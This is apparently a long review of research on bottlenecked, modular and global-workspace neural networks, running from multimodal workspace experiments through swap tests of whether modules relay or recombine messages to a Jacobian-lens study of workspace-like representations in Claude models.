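The argument for modular networks assumes that each module learns one part of the problem. This is hard to check on ordinary tasks because nobody knows the correct division. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues looked for such a division in their bouncing-balls network by giving each of six modules only one horizontal strip of the picture as input. Early in training, the active modules were largely the ones with balls in their strips, but this match weakened later. The researchers suggest that the network no longer needed constant input about the balls once it could predict their motion. That may be right, but the match would weaken in much the same way if the modules' roles had become unclear.

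Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data from known rules so they could check whether a network assigned its modules to those rules. They found that a modular design can help, but that networks that had to discover which module should handle which rule fell short of what the design could achieve. The known rules make this a fair test of specialization, but they are much simpler than the structure of real data.

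The result shows that the problem lies in training, even when the assumption behind the architecture is true. Bengio also left open a question about learning when he proposed limiting the number of elements in a thought, because he didn't settle how a system learns to choose them. There is much less reason to use a bottleneck if the modules behind it are poorly specialized, and Liu and colleagues accept that this applies to their codebook.

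### More varied training data

None of these three designs was tested on anything quite like "jump twice". The closest tests were the rotated grids and unseen mazes, which arrange familiar cells in new ways. Language tasks allow stricter tests, and ordinary networks have long had difficulty with them. *-CFQ* (2020) varied the number of training examples in a benchmark where a network translates questions into formal queries. New combinations remained difficult at every training-set size, although more data continued to help.

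More recently, Redhardt and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that standard networks do learn to handle new combinations as scale increases, provided that the training data cover the possible combinations well enough. This agrees with Sutton's argument that general methods catch up with built-in structure, but a larger model alone may not be enough, as the bouncing-balls test of the LSTM with twice the units showed. A dataset in which "jump" only appears alone might fail to meet the coverage condition however large it is.

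*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) gives some idea of how much coverage can matter when a robot learns simple commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The largest vocabulary has six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns (180 combinations), and the smallest has four, four and three (48 combinations). In each case, the robot learned from one third of the combinations and was tested on the rest. It did equally well on learned commands with both vocabularies, but its success rate on new combinations was 85.1% with the largest and only 29% with the smallest. The robot also trained on more commands with the largest vocabulary, about 60 compared with 16, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

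The older results therefore support a different claim for each design. Keeping modules inactive helped small recurrent networks handle longer gaps, disturbances, distractors and changes in the number of objects. A codebook helped with fewer objects, altered sizes and longer gaps, though its low capacity was probably not the reason. Selecting a few objects helped planning agents in rearranged and more dangerous grids.

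All of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used small networks, and none compared a bottleneck with a large modern network trained on varied data. Redhardt's result suggests that such a network might close the gap, as the agent without planning did when it had unlimited mazes to train on. But with only 50 mazes, Skipper kept a clear lead. On this evidence, the best reason to build in a bottleneck is that it can reduce the variety of training data a network needs, which is most useful where data from new situations is hard to collect.

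## Does a shared workspace help combine vision, language and action?

Photographs and text are plentiful on their own, but carefully matched pairs are scarcer. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) proposed a workspace that could learn to connect different senses mostly from unpaired data.

### The global latent workspace

The global latent workspace proposal starts with networks that have already learned separate jobs, such as recognizing images, processing text or controlling movement. Each network has a latent space, a layer that represents the main features of its input as a list of numbers. An encoder converts this list into the workspace's shared format, and a decoder converts it back into the network's own format. This requires fewer translators than connecting every pair of networks directly.

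Attention controls access to the workspace. The current task produces a query, and a network gets in if its key matches. VanRullen and Kanai also give very strong or surprising inputs a "master key" that works whatever the query is. The workspace then translates the new content into the formats of all the other networks. A network that is not connected does not receive its translation, but a copy stays available in the workspace.

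They expect the workspace to be about as large as each network's latent space, or somewhat larger, but much smaller than all the latent spaces combined. With ten networks that each use 12 numbers, a workspace of 12 numbers would have room for only a tenth of the total. With two such networks, it would have room for half, and the experiments so far have used only two or three networks.

### Training with and without pairs

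In *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023) built a shared workspace for images and descriptions. They trained a specialist module for each, froze both modules, and trained the encoders and decoders with four objectives. In the table, *x* is an image and *y* is its description. The encoders for vision and text are *e*ᵥ and *e*ₜ, and the decoders are *d*ᵥ and *d*ₜ.

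| Objective | What training aims for | Needs pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | *d*ₜ(*e*ᵥ(*x*)) ≈ *y* | Yes |
| Contrastive alignment | *e*ᵥ(*x*) ≈ *e*ₜ(*y*), with codes for unrelated items kept apart | Yes |
| Demi-cycle | *d*ᵥ(*e*ᵥ(*x*)) ≈ *x* | No |
| Full cycle | *d*ᵥ(*e*ₜ(*d*ₜ(*e*ᵥ(*x*)))) ≈ *x* | No |

In a full cycle, the system might turn a picture of a red triangle into a description and then back into a picture. If the second picture differs from the first, training uses the difference to adjust the encoders and decoders, so nobody has to supply the correct description. Translation and the two cycles can also start from a description.

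But a round trip can succeed even when the translations are wrong. If the system describes every red shape as blue and draws every "blue" shape in red, it always gets back to where it started. A few matched pairs can rule out such mistakes. Devillers and colleagues illustrate this by matching the letters a, b and c to the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Any one-to-one matching allows a successful round trip, but if the system is given that a goes with 1 and c with 3, b must go with 2.

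### How much paired data the workspace saved

The main test used Simple Shapes, a set of 500,000 small images that each show one shape on a black background. Each image's description was either a list of the shape's exact attributes or an automatically generated English sentence. The baseline was the same network without the cycle objectives, so it could learn only from images paired with their descriptions.

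With attribute lists, the network with all four objectives translated about as well after training on 5,000 pairs as the baseline did after training on 30,000, a sixfold reduction. With English sentences, the reduction was 4.5-fold. On Factory, a set of 200,000 simulated images of a table on a factory floor, the reductions were about sevenfold with attributes and 4.3-fold with sentences.

The cycle training produced these savings, not the shared format. A version of the network with the translation and full-cycle objectives, but nothing to make its image codes match its text codes, also needed far fewer pairs than the baseline. The shared format helped a classifier trained on images work on text. Devillers and colleagues trained a classifier to pick the odd one out of three images, then tested it on descriptions. It still worked well on networks trained to align their codes. On the others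 it did better than chance, but much worse than it had with images.

Limited capacity cannot explain either result, because all these versions had the same architecture and the same channel size. The channel was not narrow, either. On Simple Shapes, the workspace held 12 numbers, as many as each specialist used to encode an image or a sentence, and the exact attributes take only 11. Most of the compression had already happened inside the specialists.

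The results with sentences also depended on how the researchers trained the language specialist. They trained it to predict the attributes behind each sentence, so it had learned much of what an image would show before the system was trained on any pairs. The baseline used the same specialist, so the comparison is fair, but a system without this attribute training would probably need more pairs.

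Devillers and colleagues also trained networks on COCO, a collection of photographs with captions written by people, though they did not measure the saving on real photographs. They compared all four objectives with alignment alone, which is how OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP learns. When only 20% of the data was paired, training with all four objectives gave better matching between photographs and captions. In another test, both networks had all the pairs, and a simple classifier used their workspace codes to sort photographs from a different collection, ImageNet, into 1,000 categories. It was right 55.7% of the time with all four objectives and 50.3% with alignment alone. Since both networks had seen the same photographs and captions, the extra objectives must have improved the codes.

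The system keeps only two parts of global workspace theory, a common format and a way to translate out of it. Only one of its two specialists writes to the workspace at a time, so they don't compete for entry and no attention mechanism selects between them. The system also has no recurrence, so the workspace cannot hold its contents or update them over time.

### Transferring a skill between senses

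In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace*, Maytié, Devillers and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent that learned a task from one kind of input could perform it using another. They froze a trained workspace and used its codes as the input to a policy, the network that chooses an agent's actions. In one task, the agent had to move a shape to the centre of an image and turn it to point upwards. In the other, a simulated robot had to find and reach a table. The policy learned from either images or attribute lists, and the researchers then switched the input without further training.

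Each task was tested with every example paired and with only some paired (a quarter of the data for the robot and a hundredth for the shapes). In all four settings, policies that used the full workspace performed almost as well after the switch as before it, averaged over five training runs. AVAE, an earlier design that aligns two separate compressing networks, did so only in the shapes task with every example paired. The workspace without cycle training and the version with alignment alone did not transfer well in any setting.

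Cycle training mattered even when every example had a partner, which is surprising because there were no missing pairs to compensate for. Maytié and colleagues explain that an encoder trained only for alignment can drop details, but it must keep most of them for a decoder to reconstruct the original. This is close to the opposite of the compression argument, in which a narrow channel helps by discarding information. The ablations changed the training objectives but not the encoders, so the benefit came from how the network learned to use the channel.

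### Learning inside the workspace

A world model is a network that predicts the results of an agent's actions, so the agent can practise on imagined events as well as real ones. Dreamer, a well-known example, learns its own representation of the environment. In *Multimodal Dreaming*, Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025) instead trained a world model to predict the next workspace code. Their agent, GW-Dreamer, practised the shapes task by imagining sequences of these codes.

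The table shows how many steps in the real environment each agent needed to reach 75% of the best return any agent achieved. PPO is a standard learning method without a world model. The agent in the second row uses the same compressed image and attribute codes that feed the workspace, but keeps them separate.

| Input | PPO | With a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Just under 1,000,000 (images only) | About 200,000 (Dreamer) |
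| Separate codes | 400,000 | About 200,000 |
| Workspace code | 200,000 | 20,000 (GW-Dreamer) |

The workspace halved the number of steps for PPO and cut it to a tenth for the agent with a world model. However, these counts exclude the randomly sampled observations used to train the workspace beforehand. The agents with separate codes also used pretrained specialists but didn't have the workspace training that followed, and Dreamer had neither. GW-Dreamer's final return was also slightly below Dreamer's, and the results come from one simple environment.

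The workspace's small size might have contributed to this result. Its code had ten numbers, while the two separate codes had ten each, so GW-Dreamer had less to predict. But the shared format may have helped by removing duplication, since images and attributes describe the same shape. Repeating the experiment with workspaces of 20 or 40 numbers would help separate these explanations, but Maytié and colleagues report only one size.

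The researchers also removed one sense after training. Both agents that used the workspace stayed above the 75% mark, while the other agents with two senses failed completely. This is weak evidence about capacity, because workspace training had included many examples with only one sense. The researchers also manually gave the remaining sense full weight when they removed the other, so the workspace did not have to detect that anything was missing.

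### Attention as the gate

Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, added a gate that learns which senses to trust. If *g*ᵢ is the encoded input from sense *i*, the workspace contains

*z* = tanh(Σᵢ *α*ᵢ *g*ᵢ),

where the weights *α*ᵢ are positive and add up to one. The gate first mixes all the senses equally and computes a query from the mixture. It then compares the query with a key from each sense and uses the scores to set new weights.

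The researchers trained the workspace with random weights on clean data, then froze it. They trained classifiers on its codes, also with clean data, and froze the classifiers too. They then corrupted some of the inputs and trained the gate. On Simple Shapes, now with images, sentences and attribute lists, they added noise to two of the three inputs, and the gate learned to give noisier inputs less weight.

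The gate had only 4,544 trainable parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 for two existing fusion methods, DynMM and GMU, which the researchers trained end to end on corrupted data. The gate also did better at most noise levels absent from its training. But the 4,544 parameters cover only the last stage. On MM-IMDb, a collection of film posters and plot summaries, the workspace system had 7.98 million trainable parameters across all stages, compared with 4.48 million for DynMM and 5.01 million for GMU.

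What the gate learned carried over to new situations. After learning to ignore noise in one of five classification tasks, it worked about as well in the other four. In another test, one sense was always noisy during the gate's training but could be the only clean one afterwards. The gate's accuracy fell by less than 5%, while the accuracy of the two fusion methods fell much more. The gate computes keys for all senses with the same weights, so a common format lets it apply what it learned about one sense to another. Part of the difference may come from the order of training, though, because the encoders in the other methods learned from noisy data and adapted to one pattern of noise.

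The gate was also useful without deliberate corruption. In predicting a film's genres, learned weights scored 65.34 and random weights 60.41 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that counts every genre equally. Both workspaces held 512 numbers, so the difference came from selection. But random weights add noise of their own, so a fixed equal mixture would have been a stronger baseline.

None of this shows that the workspace needed to be small. The workspace for shapes held 32 numbers, while the codes for images and attributes held eight and ten. The gate was necessary because the workspace averages its inputs, so one bad input can corrupt the average whatever the workspace's size.

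### Searching by sight and sound

Dossa and colleagues (2024), in *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, varied the size of the workspace. Their agent moves through 3D scans of real buildings to find the source of a sound, such as a dripping sink. The sound may stop before the agent reaches it, so the agent has to remember what it heard while it searches.

This agent has the attention and recurrence that Devillers and colleagues' system lacked. Separate networks process sight and sound, each with its own memory. At every step, attention weighs their outputs against the previous contents of the workspace and a blank input, and the result updates the workspace. The new contents guide the agent's next action and feed back into both sensory networks. The baseline has the same sensory networks and a central memory of the same size, but no attention or broadcast.

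Both agents learned by imitating an expert, with five training runs at each memory size. The workspace agent reached the target about 80% of the time at every size except 256 numbers, where some runs did badly. The baseline was less reliable with small memories but became competitive with larger ones.

The workspace agent's success barely changed with memory size, and its advantage came from the baseline's trouble with small memories. If a tight limit itself improved learning, the agent should have done worse as the memory grew. Attention and broadcast seem instead to have helped the agent cope with the limit. The experiment removed attention and broadcast together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

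Dossa and colleagues conclude from the flat results that the task needs little short-term memory and is therefore a poor test of capacity. A harder task, in which the agent had to track several sounds at once, might show whether a larger workspace helps or hurts performance.

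## Does a trained network compute through its workspace?

Cutting a network's workspace can show that the network depends on it, but not what the network does with it. Suppose one module tracks who is holding each object, and another tracks where each person is. The network correctly answers "room" when asked "Where is the football?", but fails when researchers cut the workspace between the modules. Perhaps the first module sends the name of the person holding the football, Jeff, and the second looks up where Jeff is. But if the first module also has access to the locations, it may work out the whole answer and send "room", which the second merely forwards.

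Looking up Jeff is an example of recombination, in which a module combines a message with its own knowledge, as global workspace theory describes. A network could instead relay a finished answer that one module computed alone. It may be just as accurate, but its success is not evidence that specialists reason better by sharing information. The ablations by Goyal and colleagues and the removal of attention and broadcast from Dossa's agent measured only performance, so they cannot distinguish recombination from relaying.

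### A message from another input

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces a test of whether a trained network computes through its workspace. The test runs the network on one input, the recipient, but replaces one module's message with the message the same module sent for another input, the donor.

Suppose that in the recipient input, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the swap, the answering module still has the recipient's locations. If the message has no effect, the module outputs "room". If the module relays the donor's answer, it outputs "kitchen". If the message identifies Bill and the module retrieves his location from those it has stored, it outputs "hospital", which is wrong for both inputs.

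An ordinary swap test, in which the donor differs only in who has the football, could not distinguish relay from recombination. Bill would be in the hospital in both inputs, so either one would produce "hospital".

He and Wu checked their test on four small networks whose wiring determined the correct result in advance. Two could only relay and two could only recombine. The test was correct in all 4,096 cases.

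### A language model with divided knowledge

The main model, AFGW, has 6.9 million parameters and reads short lists of facts about four objects, four people and four locations. One module reads only facts like "The holder of football is Jeff", another reads only facts like "Jeff is in the room", and two more read no facts.

The network runs four rounds before producing each word. In each round, the modules look up facts, update their states and write messages. The network computes a weight for each message and for an empty option, and every module receives the weighted mixture in the next round. The output layer reads from the answering module but not the workspace, so a message can affect the answer only by changing what that module does. Training supplied the correct answers but never specified what the modules should send.

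He and Wu trained four such models, which correctly answered 98% of held-out questions that required both kinds of fact. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that required only one kind of fact. After He and Wu swapped a single message, the models gave the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap, and relayed the donor's answer in only 1.0%.

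The drop of 69 to 78 percentage points is larger than the workspace's contribution. With a blank workspace, the models answered 21 to 27% of the questions correctly, but the best possible guesses from the answering module's own facts would get 46 to 53% right. Part of the drop therefore occurs because the models never learned to manage with a blank workspace. A network trained without a workspace might do considerably better than these models do when theirs is blank.

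Further swaps showed that the message acts almost entirely by determining whose record the answering module retrieves. When He and Wu kept the donor's message but restored the module's original queries, which specify what it looks up, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they instead kept the original message and inserted the queries that the donor's message had caused, the output matched that of the full swap, again in 2,047 cases.

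The models also handled unfamiliar combinations. They correctly answered 517 of the 534 test questions whose chain of object, person and location never appeared in training. Without retraining, they also correctly answered 95% of questions about worlds with eight objects, people and locations instead of four. In a separate version with three answering modules, which held people's locations, colours and access rights, swapping one message made all three give their own recombined answers in 84% of cases, up from 3%. This is close to what Baars meant by broadcast, since each module interprets the same message using the information it holds.

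### The same design can relay

The table compares these models with others that He and Wu trained. The figures are percentages of test cases.

| Network | Correct, workspace on | Correct, workspace off | Relayed after swap | Recombined after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main AFGW models | 98.0 | 23.8 | 1.0 | 97.2 |
| Sender sees all facts, answering module's facts scrambled in training | 99.8 | 8.8 | 99.8 | 0 |
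| Sender sees all facts, none scrambled | 100 | 23.6 | 0 | 100 |
| One module reads everything | 100 | 98.5 | 0 | Not tested |

The networks in the second and third rows differ only in their training data. In both, the sending module could see all the facts. While training one network, He and Wu scrambled the answering module's own facts, so only the sender could work out the answer. Both networks had accurate facts during testing. An ordinary swap test produced the donor's answer in all 512 cases for both networks, so it could not distinguish them.

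Relay doesn't require such extreme training. He and Wu trained four more models with scrambled facts in only a quarter of the relevant examples, and these relayed the answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. This could matter when a module's information changes. When He and Wu altered the answering module's facts at test time, the fully relay-trained network's output reflected the change in none of 1,171 cases, while its counterpart's output did in all of them.

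Models trained with accurate facts learned to recombine even when they had an alternative. In eight further models, one module could see all the facts and find the answer alone, but all eight still gave the recombined answer in about 97% of cases. The split between modules made communication necessary in the main models, but it does not explain why these eight recombined.

The last row of the table describes two models with a different design, tested on a different set of two-step questions. In each model, one module reads all the facts, and the output layer also reads the workspace directly. These models answered every test question, yet replacing the broadcast to their modules in all four rounds changed none of 2,048 outputs. The module that read the facts carried out both steps in its own state.

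Removing the workspace entirely, including the output layer's input from it, lowered their accuracy to 75%. A researcher who ran only this ablation might conclude that the modules relied on the broadcast, although it was the output layer that used the workspace.

Ablation can also fail to reveal a workspace that the network uses. He and Wu added a second route between the two fact-reading modules and trained two models with the workspace blank in half of the examples. Blanking the workspace after training made the models lose only 22 and 6 of 512 answers. Filling it with the broadcast from another input made them lose 96 and 84. Swapping one message produced 76 and 134 new recombined answers, while random changes of the same size produced 3 and 2. The models could answer mostly without the workspace, but they still used its contents when it was available.

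The swap test can also work in an ordinary transformer if researchers know where to look for the message. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, He and Wu used a task in which the model first names an owner and later looks up that person's locker code. Swapping the internal representation of the name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 of 128.

### Competition, capacity and the missing baseline

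In Baars's theory, specialists compete for entry to the workspace. To test whether this competition matters, He and Wu fixed the weights of the four modules and the empty option at one fifth each. These models answered 97.7% of questions correctly, compared with 98.0% for models that learned their weights. Swapping one message produced the recombined answer in 89.6% of cases with fixed weights and 97.2% with learned weights, while swapping all three usable messages produced it in 97.7% of cases for both designs. Competition therefore concentrated more of the information in one message but barely improved accuracy.

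This is evidence that competition wasn't needed in this task, where only two modules had facts to contribute. Selection could matter much more with more senders or noisy inputs, as it did when Bertin-Johannet and colleagues trained a gate to discount corrupted senses.

Recombination also occurred without a shared broadcast, in another variant where each module selected what to read from the other modules' separate messages. Swapping one message produced the recombined answer in 410 and 399 of 512 cases in the two models tested, compared with 23 and 18 without the swap.

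The experiments also provide little evidence about low capacity. An AFGW message contains 640 numbers, more than the 192 in each module's own state, and identifying one of four people takes only two bits. He and Wu did not train versions with progressively smaller messages.

The experiments also did not compare AFGW's accuracy with that of a matched network without a workspace. The closest comparison is the model whose single reader ignored the broadcast, but that model had a different task. The results therefore don't show whether an ordinary transformer of the same size would have answered the football questions equally well. They show that a network can learn to compute through a workspace, but not that it benefits from doing so.

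### Removing parts of trained agents

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) built four agents for small grid worlds and removed parts of them after training. The first agent reacts only to its current view, and the second also has a recurrent memory. The third adds a workspace with four slots of 16 numbers each. The fourth adds a self-model, which uses the workspace and other internal signals to predict whether the agent's decision will be correct. All four learned by imitating a program that always gave the right action.

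The workspace in these agents is closer to a short-term store than to Baars's broadcast. New content goes into the first empty slot without competing for entry, and in the third agent only the network that chooses actions reads the slots.

In Phua's main workspace test, an agent sees two brief cues, moves around for a while, and then has to report one cue and later the other. Across 20 training runs, the workspace agent reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes with four workspace slots, 28.1% with two slots, and 0% with the workspace turned off. Phua concludes that workspace capacity is causally necessary for access to the information. The experiment's design made it necessary, because the cues could reach the agent's decisions only through the workspace.

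The same wiring makes the comparison with the simpler agents unfair. At full capacity, the workspace agent chose the right action 90.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% and 15.2% for the two agents without a workspace. Without a workspace, those two agents never received the cues, so they were guessing. In a smaller trial of five runs, an agent with a self-model but no workspace did see the cues and averaged 79.9%, though its results varied widely between runs. That comparison is more useful, but the agents still differed in several ways.

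Removing two slots from an agent trained with four is also different from training an agent with only two. The agent trained with four may have spread its information across all of them, whereas an agent trained with two could learn to store both cues in those two slots. The bouncing-balls experiment by Goyal and colleagues is better evidence about capacity because it compared networks built with different numbers of slots.

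Phua also reports that an index of broadcasting fell from 0.66 with four slots to 0.03 with two. The index measures how evenly each slot's similarity is spread over the other slots. With two slots, each can be compared with only one other, so the formula gives a value near zero whatever the agent does. With four equally similar slots, the formula gives 0.67. The fall therefore reflects the number of slots and does not show that fewer parts of the agent were using the information.

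In another experiment, Phua added random noise to the workspace. The accuracy of the agent without a self-model fell to 75% when the noise was only about 4% as large as the signal, while the agent with a self-model stayed above 80% even with noise at 50%. The self-model may protect accuracy by compressing the workspace and removing the noise, so Phua tested whether other compressing layers would have the same effect.

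Phua replaced the self-model with other layers that output 64 numbers, but this was a weak control. The best replacement, a small learned network, was correct 87.9% of the time without noise and 75% of the time at a noise level of about 2%. The workspace itself contains 4 × 16 = 64 numbers, so this layer did not have to discard anything. The self-model also has 64 numbers, but its activity varied along only about two independent directions. A fairer control would have forced the other layers to compress as much.

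In a more informative control, the agent with a self-model remained robust when its actions came directly from the workspace, bypassing the self-model. Compression on the way to the action therefore cannot explain the whole advantage. Phua attributes the advantage more broadly to the agent's architecture and training, which included an extra objective for predicting the agent's own mistakes. Testing a workspace agent with the same objective but no self-model would help separate those causes.

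### Size and the number of signals

The number of slots in a workspace and the length of their vectors show how much information it could hold, but not how much it carries. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) proposes a way to measure the difference. The method treats a group of *k* units as a possible workspace and the rest of the network as both the source of its input and the destination for its output.

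It then asks which patterns of activity the rest of the network can produce in the group, and which patterns in the group affect the rest of the network later. A pattern that meets only one of these conditions cannot pass information through. Kanai combines the two calculations in one matrix, whose singular values *η*₁, *η*₂, …, *η*ₖ give the strengths of the independent signals that enter the group and come out again. Dividing each strength by their total gives its share, *p*ᵢ. The effective number of signals is

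*D* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

If four signals have equal strength, *D* is 4. If one has 70% of the total strength and the other three have 10% each, *D* is about 2.6. If one signal has all the strength, *D* is 1, however many units the group contains. *D* counts signals rather than possible messages, since one signal can take many values.

Kanai tested the measure on a simulated network of 64 units. The network had a four-unit workspace built into it and a four-unit hub strongly connected to everything else. The workspace carried 3.84 effective signals and the hub carried 1.00, because the hub's units all did nearly the same thing.

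The number of signals is not enough on its own. Another four-unit group contained two good receivers and two good senders, with almost no connection between the two pairs. Its *D* was 2.96, but it passed on only 14.5% of the signal strength that its separate abilities to receive and send would allow. Kanai therefore separately reports strength, alignment between input and output, number of signals, and breadth of routing.

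This distinction complicates experiments that vary the number of slots. An eight-slot workspace may carry only one useful signal, so removing four slots may not narrow the channel in practice. Counting signals also cannot show whether the workspace relays information or recombines it, because a finished answer can vary in as many ways as a person's name. Kanai tested the measure on simulations and on brain recordings from macaques, so its usefulness for workspaces trained on machine learning tasks has not been established.

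### A checklist for claims that a bottleneck helped

The problems with these experiments, and with those on earlier architectures, suggest questions to ask of any reported gain:

1. Did the comparison network receive the same information? If only the workspace network could see the cues, its higher score says nothing about the value of a workspace.
2. Did both networks have the same parameters, computation, training data, training objectives and number of tuning attempts? A gain may come from any of these.
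3. Did the researchers train separate networks with smaller and larger channels? Removing slots from a finished network tests whether it depends on them. If low capacity helps learning, the advantage should shrink when networks learn with more room.
4. Was the channel narrow in practice? Its size should be compared with the states it connects and, where possible, with the number of independent signals it carries.
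5. Which feature produced the gain? Selection, broadcast, persistent memory and extra training signals need separate controls.
6. Did the researchers change the messages as well as remove them? The swapped input should give different answers for ignoring, relaying and recombining. Blanking the channel and filling it with another input's messages can also give very different results.
7. Does the gain appear in the situations that the bottleneck is supposed to help with, such as new combinations, and does it persist when the other network gets more varied training data?
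8. Is the gain larger than the variation between training runs, and is it worth the added computation and lost information?

Questions 4 and 6 concern how the network works, while the others mainly concern whether and why it performs better. A workspace that only relays answers may still be useful if it beats a matched baseline, but its designers would need an explanation for the improvement other than specialists combining their information.

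The 2021 planning agent by Zhao and colleagues satisfies more items on this list than most of the experiments discussed so far. But its extra training signal leaves question 2 open, and a swap test would be needed to show how the agent used the objects it selected.

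## Do language models form a workspace without being built with one?

In nearly all the networks discussed so far, the designers built in a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for one in ordinary language models, which have no such component. They work at Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reproduced the main results on a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, and a larger one, Opus 4.5.

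They report that a small set of the models' internal representations behaves much like the contents of a global workspace. The models can put these representations into words, reason with them and use them for many purposes, while most other processing continues without them.

### The Jacobian lens

Experiments on people usually treat information as consciously accessible if the person can report it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore searched for representations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

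A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its results to it. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, *W*, to score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The last vector is therefore easy to interpret, but those in the middle layers are harder because later layers still have to transform them.

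The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what the later layers would do on average. Let *h*(*l*, *t*) be the vector at layer *l* and position *t*. A small change to it alters the final vectors at position *t* and at every later position *t*′. For very small changes the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

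*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*).

The averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. In a story about a spider called Boris, the representation of a spider might raise the score of "Boris". Across a thousand unrelated texts, this effect almost vanishes, but the general tendency to raise the score of "spider" remains.

To interpret a vector *h* from layer *l*, the researchers compute

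scores = *W* × norm(*J*ₗ*h*),

where "norm" stands for the rescaling that the network applies before its output. The tokens with the highest scores form the reading. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*ₗ. It gives similar readings in the last few layers but less intelligible ones earlier.

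Multiplying *W* by *J*ₗ also gives one vector for each token, called its J-lens vector. The researchers use these vectors to exchange one concept for another. Suppose the vectors for "spider" and "ant" are perpendicular and one unit long, and an activation contains 3 units of the first and 0.5 of the second. After the swap, it contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the rest of the activation is unchanged. If the two vectors overlap, the researchers first calculate how much each contributes. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer to the question about legs from 8 to 6.

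### The J-space and its capacity

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough J-lens vectors could be combined to rebuild almost any activation, and the whole residual stream would count as the workspace. To avoid this, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space at each layer as the set of all weighted sums of at most *k* J-lens vectors, with non-negative weights and *k* usually no higher than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest vector in that set, and the remainder is the activation minus that vector.

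The J-space part of an activation is held in the same numbers as the rest, and only the analysis separates them, whereas the slots in Goyal's workspace layer are a separate store.

The researchers measured the limit of 25 by rebuilding activations from a growing number of J-lens vectors until adding another helped less than adding a random direction would. They found almost no active J-lens vectors in the first third of the network. From there until shortly before the output, the typical number was about 25. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained.

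Twenty-five vectors can represent far fewer than 25 ideas. After a model read the word "shark", for example, the lens also listed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". To count separate ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked which ones appeared among the top 25 readings at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read appeared at a time, and just one or two at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

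In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) consider 25 too high an estimate of capacity, because many of the vectors describe facets of one object or scene. They think the contents may be closer to a single state of mind. But the count could also be too low, because the lens cannot list concepts that have no single-token name.

It is also unclear whether six is a limit, because the model was only reading the lists and there was no obvious need to keep old words active. A test with two simultaneous tasks gives better evidence of a limit. The model could hold two concepts at the same position, but it had difficulty solving a multi-step sum while holding an unrelated concept. Competition for limited capacity would explain this, but so would the interference between overlapping codes that Frankland and colleagues describe.

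### Does the model use what the lens finds?

The readings might merely reflect decisions the network makes elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues first tested this on the model's reports, asking it to think of a sport and name it. When they replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in the J-space, the model named rugby.

They then checked whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. They estimated each concept's full representation from the model's activity after requests such as "Tell me about lightning", subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's J-space part put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while an equally large swap of the remainder did so in 5%.

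Reporting a word is close to what the lens measures, so success there is not very surprising. For a harder test, the researchers used 90 reasoning questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying a country before naming its capital. They estimated the representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging over prompts that implied it in different ways. The J-space part of this representation typically explained 10 to 15% of its variation. The table shows how often each swap changed the model's first choice to the answer that fits the new concept.

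| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The two concepts' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the full representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space contents held fixed | 6% |

The last row explains most of the 28%. Later layers could compute the concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space, and when the researchers prevented this, the remainder had little effect.

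The change from 8 legs to 6 resembles the recombined answers in He and Wu's test, since later layers seem to combine the inserted concept with what they store about ants. But the vector for "ant" might already contain a trace of "6", so Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. When Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 also reached the top of the readings in the order the calculation requires.

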